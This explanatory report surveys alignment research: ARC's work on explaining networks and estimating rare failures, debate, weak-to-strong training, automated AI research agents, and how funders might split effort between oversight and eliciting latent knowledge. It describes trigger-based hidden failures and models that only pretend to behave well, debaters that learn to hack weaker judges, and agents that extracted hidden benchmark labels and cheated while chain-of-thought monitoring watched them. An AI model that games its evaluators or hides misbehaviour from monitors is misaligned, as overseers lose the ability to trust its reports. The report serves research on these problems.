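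An explanation could pass trivially by containing the answer. The principle therefore requires one explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network, and the explanation must be too short to list every answer. Under a further version of the principle, an algorithm can build the explanation as the network trains, in about the time that training takes. If so, explaining a network would roughly double the computation needed to produce it.

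The Alignment Research Center researcher who described the programme in 2026 gives a reason for watching a model's training. Most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If someone could scramble a model's weights in the same way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. But an observer watching throughout training could record each structure as it formed.

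The evidence for the principle is an intuition and a few solved problems. The intuition is that if a network's average output differs from a simple estimate by too much to be chance, its structure must contain a reason, and knowing that reason should be at least as useful as a random sample. The solved problems include the volume of the overlap between random half-spaces, the chance of satisfying a random logical formula, and the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a random matrix. All involve random objects, which have little structure to find. ARC is mainly interested in trained networks, where it expects an explanation to do much better than sampling.

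### Estimating rare failures

Sampling is particularly bad at detecting rare events. If a model does something terrible on one in a billion inputs, a test on a million inputs will almost certainly miss it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, points out that a rare failure can become common when conditions change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then would have very little chance of exposing it.

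Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often it does something rare. Neyman and colleagues imagine a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a report is therefore 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. Multiplying the separate estimates works only if the conditions are independent, which someone would need to establish from the network's structure.

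ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton) compares two kinds of method for estimating the probability of a rare output, using small transformer language models with one to four layers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for the bias this introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the probability from its tail. Both did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which relies on finding the right inputs, did better than this early attempt at reasoning from the model's internals.

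ARC would like to train models against such estimates. One part of the system would search for kinds of input on which a catastrophe is likely, and training would then lower the estimated probability. This requires a detector that can identify a catastrophe from the model's output. ARC acknowledges that a model more capable than the detector could fool it, and treats this as a separate problem from estimating how often the detector fires. That problem closely resembles eliciting latent knowledge, because the model has information showing that its plan is catastrophic and the evaluator lacks it.

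### Cumulants in place of samples

ARC's most complete result on neural networks so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies the same function to every number in the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The width *n* is how many numbers each layer has.

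The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The network's weights are random, as they are before training. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. Wu and colleagues instead track how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs.

They describe each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method, cumulant propagation, works like this:

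1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. At each matrix multiplication, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each ReLU or similar function, approximate the new cumulants by replacing the function with a series of polynomials and keeping the first few terms.
4. At the last layer, return the estimated means.

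A setting *K* determines the highest order of cumulant to track. Higher values cost more and usually give better estimates in wide networks.

The third step uses the same kind of correction as the example with two normal variables. If *Z*ᵢ and *Z*ⱼ are jointly normal, and φ is the function applied to each, then

Cov[φ(*Z*ᵢ), φ(*Z*ⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/*k*!) · *a*ₖ · *b*ₖ · Cov[*Z*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ]ᵏ,

where *k* runs from 1 upwards, and the coefficients *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ depend on φ and on the mean and variance of each variable. If φ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, the *k* = 1 term for standard normal variables with correlation 0.6 is 0.6/(2π), the first correction in that example.

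The formula also shows why the method suits wide networks. Two different values in the same layer typically have a covariance of around 1/√*n*, which is 1/16 at width 256. With a correlation of 1/16 instead of 0.6, the first-order estimate in the example would be off by less than 0.00001, about a thousand times less than before. But a value's covariance with itself does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the researchers had to handle repeated values separately and track one extra total when *K* is odd. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

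### How much it saves

Let ε² be the acceptable mean squared error. Running an input through a network of width *n* and fixed depth takes about *n*² operations, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes on the order of *n*²/ε² operations in total. Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version of their method needs the same order of operations. When ε² is on the order of 1/*n*² or smaller, a version that stores the cumulants more compactly needs only on the order of *n*/ε², fewer by a factor of *n*. At width 256, an error of 1/*n*² corresponds to about 65,000 sampled runs. These results ignore constant factors, so they guarantee an advantage only once the network is wide enough. The proofs also assume that the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU is not.

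The experiments used ReLU and compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion samples. At width 256, they gave these results:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of cumulant propagation compared with sampling at the same cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | Squared error about 10–100 times lower, and over 100 times lower in some cases |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once *K* reaches 4 |

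With 4 hidden layers, ARC's method kept its advantage over plain sampling across computing budgets that differed by a factor of ten million. Spreading the sampled inputs out evenly improved on plain sampling by a factor of 10 at most, so the weakness of plain sampling does not fully explain the advantage.

The method did particularly well on rare events. The researchers changed the last step of a 4-layer network so that it returned 1 only when a value exceeded 3, which made the average output a small probability. With enough compute for roughly 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than always guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,695. With the same compute, the method had a relative error of under 30% on probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative tested down to roughly one in 50 million.

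The compute figures count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current code spends most of its time on operations that make up a small fraction of that count. The researchers expect more engineering to fix this. They also trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimizing their estimate of the difference between the two. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees hold only for random networks and stop applying as training proceeds.

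### The distance to a language model

This is a success on a problem where sampling is the standard method, and ARC supported it with proofs as well as experiments. But a language model differs from these networks in nearly every way that matters. It is a transformer rather than an MLP, it has many more layers, and its inputs are text, for which nobody has a formula. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows no faster than (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, which would make a deep network manageable if it were wide enough. They have not proved this, and they don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases without limit.

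The most important difference is training, which selects weights because they work together. Random weights produce small, unremarkable correlations, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Neyman and colleagues studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second set of weights was trained. They did not expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones. They proposed storing the missing structure in the explanation and reported substantial progress but no solution. They also thought their eventual algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

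Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but leave the details to future work. According to the 2026 account by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be a "huge red flag". The public contest that ARC launched with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions, also concerns random MLPs. Christiano writes that if he gave GPT-5.6 randomly generated maths problems, he could measure how often it solved them but could not predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

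### A former researcher's objections

Matolcsi thinks ARC's work may produce a useful technique, but doubts that the full plan can succeed. His main worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data, and they appeared together because of American politics. ARC has to accept some such facts as given. But if it accepts too many, "the model behaves nicely when asked to" could be one of them, and the explanation would miss a model that was only pretending to behave well.

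A researcher who had recently rejoined ARC replied in 2026 that its position had become bolder. ARC was once willing to accept facts such as a queen being worth nine pawns without explanation. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, so it should be able to predict from a chess network's weights how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out games. It allows unexplained facts only about the data, and prefers simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack", whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

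The reply makes ARC's claim easier to disprove, since ARC could no longer blame the outside world for a failure on a chess network. It does not yet show that the distinction works on a model trained on internet text, whose weights mix facts about the world with the mechanisms for using them. Another ARC researcher first hoped to postpone the question, but then conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid it.

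Matolcsi also asks how an algorithm would choose what to explain first. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity accounts for both. An algorithm that earned credit for deeper explanations could use all its computation working out the theory of gravity and never get to the deception. ARC replied in 2026 that nobody has to set priorities, because the explanation grows during training as a general account of the network, and the estimator works out unimportant details by using more computation when a question requires them. ARC accepts that choosing which facts about the data to model raises a similar problem, and proposes to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss.

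A third objection is that explanations that refer to goals may not distinguish an AI that protects the diamond from one that tampers with the cameras. People expect food in the shops because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. Likewise, the explanation for the vault's cameras showing a diamond might be that a competent AI wants them to, which is true in both cases. The reply discusses only the case in which the vault's AI builds another AI to do the job. According to the reply, ARC's methods would indeed not guarantee the second system's alignment, but ARC never promised this.

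False alarms are another problem, and one of the ARC researchers who replied counted them among the objections that worried him most. If the vault's AI stops a thief with a method that doesn't occur in the trusted scenes, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason, and the detector may flag a good outcome. The rarer such cases are in the trusted data, the more often the detector will be wrong about them in use. The same researcher also worried that the estimator's error could hide a very small probability of catastrophe.

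Together, ARC's replies shift most of the difficulty to explaining trained networks in settings where everything is well defined. This is a sensible way to test the programme, because a failure there would show up before anyone had to deal with text from the internet. But so far the replies are only plans, and none includes a result on a trained network.

### A prerequisite for eliciting latent knowledge

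The 2026 result is progress on a prerequisite for eliciting latent knowledge, not on the problem itself. It shows that the average behaviour of a network with random weights can be calculated from those weights with less computation than running the network would take. Such a network has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. Even if ARC extended the result to trained networks, it might learn how often a model reports that the diamond is safe without learning how often the report is true.

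In the plan, mechanistic anomaly detection would connect the two. The 2026 account of ARC's programme describes it as optional and mostly on hold while researchers work on understanding why models get a low loss. This order makes sense because researchers need an explanation before they can check whether it covers a new case. Christiano also argues that a mechanistic account of why a model's predictions are good would help predict when they will stop being good, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. This benefit depends on the bet to which he gives less than even odds.

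ARC described a suitable test in 2022, set in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders move across the grid, and a model predicts the readings of two sensors. In the trusted data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, the cause is a single glider travelling from one to the other. In new cases, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing by coincidence. ARC expected that simply training a classifier would distinguish the two situations. A method that instead used an explanation of the model, with no examples of the coincidence, would have to find an explanation in a trained network and then recognise a case that it doesn't cover.

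## Deciding whether to move oversight resources

A researcher who moves from scalable oversight to eliciting latent knowledge gives up whatever they would have achieved in oversight. Debate and weak-to-strong training both produced notable results in 2026, and researchers now understand better where they fail, so this loss is larger than it would be if the two methods had stalled.

### Debate with a weaker judge

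Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and early experiments had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

Training is a harder test than judging because it reinforces any answer the judge wrongly accepts, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems with a smaller, weaker Gemini model as the judge. The model being trained wrote a solution as "Alice" and criticised it as "Bob". The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward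 was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Adding Bob kept the judge reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model rewarded from the answer key. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the other two, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider the stability more important, because without an answer key nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

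The game needed careful balancing. In preliminary runs with no word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left Bob less room to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such measures, debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its easier problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of its hidden reasoning.

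Debate also depends on conditions that developers can check in advance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. Adding a critic helped three pairs, mostly because the judges stopped accepting wrong answers, and had no effect on the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and later rounds of argument added little. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge.

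Human judges can gain more from debate. Carro and colleagues gave 507 people questions about unfamiliar science, such as mirror life, and arranged the groups so that about half the people in each started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the *p*-value for that rise is 1.0, so it is not evidence of a real effect.

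Results for AI judges were mixed in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. These judges started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve, which makes the contrast in the paper's title less clear-cut. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

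A judge who is right 58% of the time is better than one who is right 41% of the time, but still a poor source of training labels. If the debaters know the right answer in the remaining cases, reading it from their activations would be very useful. Debate may itself be a way to elicit some of that latent knowledge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges best when they defended what they believed, although arguing the other side sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments.

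### What a strong student learns from a weak teacher

Researchers measure weak-to-strong training by the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial fraction of the gap, even though training rewarded the student for reproducing the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. Some later tests recovered less. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used comparisons of chatbot replies as the task, and two of them spent seven days tuning four established methods but recovered only 0.23 of the gap.

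Theorists disagree about why the student improves on its teacher. The student may be able to represent more than the teacher, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or its training may stop before it has learned the teacher's errors. If the last explanation is right, its advantage over the teacher will shrink as training continues.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes how a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. Suppose one teacher is right 90% of the time but always accepts confident-sounding answers, and another is right 80% of the time with scattered mistakes. A student can learn to accept confident-sounding answers, but scattered mistakes have no pattern to learn, so it may do better with the second teacher. Developers need some correct labels to find out which teacher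 suits a given student, and they have none for the questions that ELK is meant for.

The theory covers simplified students, but it agrees with Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes. It also suggests that the problem gets worse as students become more capable, because they can represent more of the mistakes people make. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that students with weak teachers still do worse than students with correct labels, and that a teacher's confident errors can do far more damage when the student meets unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that direct imitation can make a strong student lose some of its existing ability. To address this, it teaches the student the *difference* between a better and a worse weak model.

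Weak-to-strong training also shares a weakness with label-free elicitation. In the 2023 experiment, the student recovered more of the gap if it first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. Harris and colleagues read this as evidence that the student can correct its teacher when the right concept is already salient to it. CCS and ICM also need the right concept to be salient, and researchers have repeatedly made them fail by removing that condition.

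### Which results would favour a transfer

Bad news for oversight is therefore not always good news for ELK. The table sorts some possible findings by their effect on each.

| Possible finding | Effect on oversight | Effect on ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Judges do worse as debaters get stronger, while probes on the debaters stay accurate | Weakens it | Strengthens it |
| Debate keeps working as the gap between judge and debater grows | Strengthens it | Makes it less urgent |
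| Judges ignore critiques that are correct | Calls for better judges | Little effect |
| Strong students copy their teachers' systematic errors | Weakens weak-to-strong training | Weakens probes fitted to the same labels, but not CCS |
| Methods work only when the right concept is salient | Weakens weak-to-strong training | Weakens CCS and ICM |
| The model has not worked out the answer | Leaves debaters with nothing to reveal | Leaves nothing to elicit |

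Only the first of these clearly supports moving people, and there is some evidence for one half of it. Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared four oversight games and found that oversight succeeded less often in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger, though debate did best.

Researchers could test the other half with existing methods. Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic used problems with an answer key and produced a series of models that were progressively better at fooling the judge. Researchers could fit a probe to one of the early models and test whether it still separates right from wrong answers in the later ones. If it did, it would have recovered knowledge that the judge had lost access to. If it failed at the same rate as the judge, the transfer would have had no benefit in this setting.

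### What each kind of work can absorb

Moving people and money into ELK helps only if the field can use them. The work falls roughly into four kinds, which differ a good deal in what they need.

| Work | Skills | Compute | Feedback | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building testbeds | Fine-tuning, experiment design, sometimes laboratory science | Low to moderate | Fast for planted secrets, slow for laboratory facts | Heavy at the design stage |
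| Stress-testing methods | Standard machine learning | Moderate | Fast | Light to moderate |
| Developing elicitation methods | Machine learning, ideas about model internals | Low to moderate | Fast on a benchmark, unclear beyond it | Moderate |
| ARC-style theory | Research mathematics | Low at present | Fast for numerical checks, slow for proofs and definitions | Heavy |

Stress-testing is the easiest work to expand. Canavan and colleagues published their code and datasets, so a new team could build on them by adding a method or a distraction. But their team had about one experienced researcher for every one or two newcomers, and at that ratio the field can't grow faster than its supply of mentors.

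Small teams can also develop new methods. Harris and colleagues were a team of four, one independent and two from a student AI safety group at Georgia Tech, and they ran models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on university computing clusters. But small experiments can leave the result uncertain, and the team describes its own as proofs of concept. A funder who pays for ten such projects will probably get ten promising methods but little evidence about which would work on questions nobody can check.

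Good testbeds would let researchers distinguish between the methods, but they are harder to build than they seem. Wen and colleagues worked hard to close loopholes in three datasets and still left several open. On the maths problems, the most common answer was often the right one, so a method could score well without using the weak teacher or the student's own knowledge. An ELK testbed can fail in more ways, because its builders must also make sure that the model has the knowledge and that no surface feature reveals it. Building one requires people who have seen benchmarks fail, and oversight teams have such people.

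ARC's theory is the hardest work to expand by moving resources into it. Wu and colleagues' paper has six authors, all at ARC. Its experiments use networks at most 256 values wide, so extra processors would make little difference yet. Newcomers could work on parts with a clear numerical target, such as a lower error for a given amount of computation, but the parts that connect the theory to ELK have no such target. A debate researcher who has spent years on reinforcement learning may take a long time to become useful on those parts, if they ever do.

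The compute that a transfer frees may also be poorly suited to ELK research. Debate training updated every weight of a large Gemini model over many steps of reinforcement learning, while most ELK experiments leave the weights alone or change only a few. Cutting one large debate run could free enough compute for many probing projects, but those projects would still lack mentors and trustworthy tests.

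### Where the money goes now

The largest public programme with published figures is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000.

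Those numbers suggest that alignment research has more willing people than funded places. A funder could therefore expand ELK by paying for new applicants and leave oversight teams as they are. But the figures cover all of alignment and do not show how many applicants could do good work on ELK. The successful projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The institute describes three of them, none of which aims to read what a model knows: one is building an AI whose verifier checks another component's hypotheses, one applies the economics of incentives to AI, and one tries to make the outcome of training more predictable.

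According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the programme's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing credits and regular advice from one of the institute's own alignment researchers. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported up to £5 million in credits. The advice may be the scarcest of these, because mentors are in short supply. When the institute announced the first grants, it promised a new round that summer, but its website later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. A researcher who left a secure oversight job for a single grant would therefore be taking a real risk.

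Funders and laboratories agree that alignment needs more effort, but that does not commit them to ELK. When the programme launched, Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in a UK government statement. Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, write that they have many more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who work on oversight, call better ways to balance the debate game an essential direction for future work. All three statements support expanding alignment research, but none is evidence that debate has people to spare.

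### Research that AI agents can do

Automated researchers change the comparison because they lower the value of human time more on some tasks than on others. Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem on which human tuning had recovered 0.23. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They recovered 0.97 in five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

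One of the agents' methods came from ELK research. It trained a CCS probe on the strong model's activations and used the weak teacher's labels to decide which side of the probe counted as true, which a weak teacher can do even if it is often wrong about individual questions. The method then gave more weight to examples on which the probe and teacher agreed, and after some further steps it recovered 0.93 of the gap. This result is the most concrete sign so far that the two fields can help each other, although the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, so human opinion determined the correct answers.

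The scores probably overstate how well the agents did. The agents could submit unlimited answers to the scoring program, and some changed one prediction at a time to work out the hidden labels. In the coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked. When the researchers tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which could be noise.

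*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten known problems, such as flattery and deception, each with public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers after about six hours of search on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person.

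Chen and colleagues say they chose these problems because success is measurable, and they name scalable oversight and ELK as examples of alignment work that is hard to supervise. Anthropic also describes measuring the success of alignment research as enormously challenging. Agents can therefore speed up the scorable parts of both fields, such as tuning a weak-to-strong method or searching for a better probe on a fixed testbed. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They hope that giving agents well-specified problems will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones.

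This gives funders a reason to move some people to ELK while leaving agents and compute on oversight problems that can be scored. It also makes the quality of ELK testbeds more important. Agents that can try hundreds of methods will find whatever shortcut a testbed contains, and a planted secret leaves plenty of room for shortcuts. Developers would need to withhold some testbeds from the agents, including some where the hidden knowledge is of a different kind.

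Agents also create a new use for ELK. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, partly by reading the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. One agent wrote that rerunning an unchanged method was "just a lottery" and therefore rational. This monitoring works only while the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they propose training agents to be easier to monitor. If written reasoning became less informative, a working ELK method, which would read a model's internals, would be worth more but no easier to find.

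### A worked allocation

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a funder controls 20 researcher-years, each of which now yields 1 unit of progress in oversight. The funder could move them to an ELK approach that has a 20% chance of working. Each would then yield 3 units if the approach works and 0.2 units if it doesn't, because some of the tools and negative results would still be useful.

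A transferred year then yields an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.76 units, so moving everyone gives 15.2 units and keeping everyone gives 20. On these numbers, a full transfer makes sense only if the chance of success is above about 29%.

The funder could also spend 4 researcher-years on a trial and put the other 16 wherever the result points. Assume that the trial produces only a verdict. If the verdict is always right, the total is

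16 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 22.4.

If it is right only 80% of the time, there are four cases:

| Does the approach work? | Trial's verdict | Probability | Yield of 16 years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Works | 0.16 | 48 | 7.7 |
| Yes | Doesn't work | 0.04 | 16 | 0.6 |
| No | Doesn't work | 0.64 | 16 | 10.2 |
| No | Works | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

The total is 19.1, slightly less than the funder would get by leaving everyone in oversight. The trial is worth running only if its result is correct at least 86% of the time.

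The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Keep everyone | Move everyone | Trial, always right | Trial, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15.2 | 22.4 | 19.1 |
| Chance of success is 10% | 20 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 16.3 |
| Chance of success is 40% | 20 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 24.7 |
| A working approach yields 5 | 20 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 24.2 |
| An oversight year yields 0.7 | 14 | 15.2 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
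| The trial takes 2 researcher-years | 20 | 15.2 | 25.2 | 21.5 |
| Trial years yield 0.76 each | 20 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

No plan is best in every row. At a 10% chance of success, keeping everyone in oversight is best, even compared with a perfect trial. At 40%, moving everyone is better than a trial that is right 80% of the time. If agents take over much of the scorable work in oversight, a human year in oversight might yield 0.7, and then even moving everyone is better than keeping them there. The last two rows support a small trial that also produces something useful, such as a public testbed or a set of stress tests.

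The total also depends on the kind of mistake the trial makes. If the trial recognises every approach that works but also passes one failing approach in five, the total is 20.4. If it passes half of the failing approaches, the total drops to 17.3. Trials of ELK methods are prone to this mistake because the methods can do well on ordinary benchmarks and then fail without visible signs. A funder may therefore do better to improve the trial before running it. If a fifth researcher-year raised the trial's accuracy from 80% to 95%, the total would rise from 19.1 to 20.2, even though fewer years would remain for the main work.

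The example treats researchers as interchangeable, but the first few people to move would probably be the best suited, and the twentieth might have no mentor. It also assumes that an approach either works or doesn't, but an average-case tool could help with monitoring even if it did nothing for ARC's worst-case aim. Nobody has measured any of the example's inputs. Christiano's figure of about 10% is for ARC reaching its most ambitious goals in time, so it can't be used as the chance that some simpler method works.

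### The case for a large transfer, a staged one or none

Christiano comes closest to supporting a large transfer. ARC originally argued that debate could work as intended and still leave the reporter simulating a well-informed human. If that is right, more work on debate can't solve the hardest part of the problem, and it is better to start on an alternative early because theory takes time. Christiano also thinks that existing methods might break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the worked example, this would amount to a much higher reward for success, and raising the yield from 3 to 5 is enough to make a full transfer better than staying. But his case is for expanding ARC, which can use only some of the people who work on oversight. Anyone who wants to move the rest needs to say which other ELK programme would take them.

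Support for a staged transfer comes mainly from researchers who have seen methods fail. Canavan and colleagues' call for more realistic test data and Wen and colleagues' view that evaluations are the bottleneck both support this approach, although neither group discusses how to split a budget. A first stage might pay a few experienced oversight researchers to build testbeds with facts that people get wrong but experts can measure, and to run debate and probes on the same questions. The funder would set conditions for a second stage in advance, such as requiring a method to beat better prompting on a kind of hidden knowledge its developers had never seen. The plan's weakness is that a cautious funder can always ask for one more test, and if the 2021 argument is right, the delay would use up time needed for work on the theory.

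Steady results in debate research are one reason to leave oversight resources where they are. Kenton and colleagues call their results a positive update on the feasibility of debate, and Carro and colleagues see debate as a viable path toward human oversight of more capable systems. Neither group argues against ELK, but a funder could reasonably conclude that debate is improving and that this is a bad time to break up its teams. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes supports the same choice, as does Christiano's own view that existing methods may fail mainly because developers implement them poorly.

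A weakness of this last position is that debate researchers, like ELK researchers, can't score their method on questions that nobody can check. Kenton and colleagues chose maths because it has an answer key, and Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their finding extends to fuzzier subjects. A testbed of facts that people misjudge and experts can later measure would help both fields, so a funder who doubts ELK still has a reason to pay for one.
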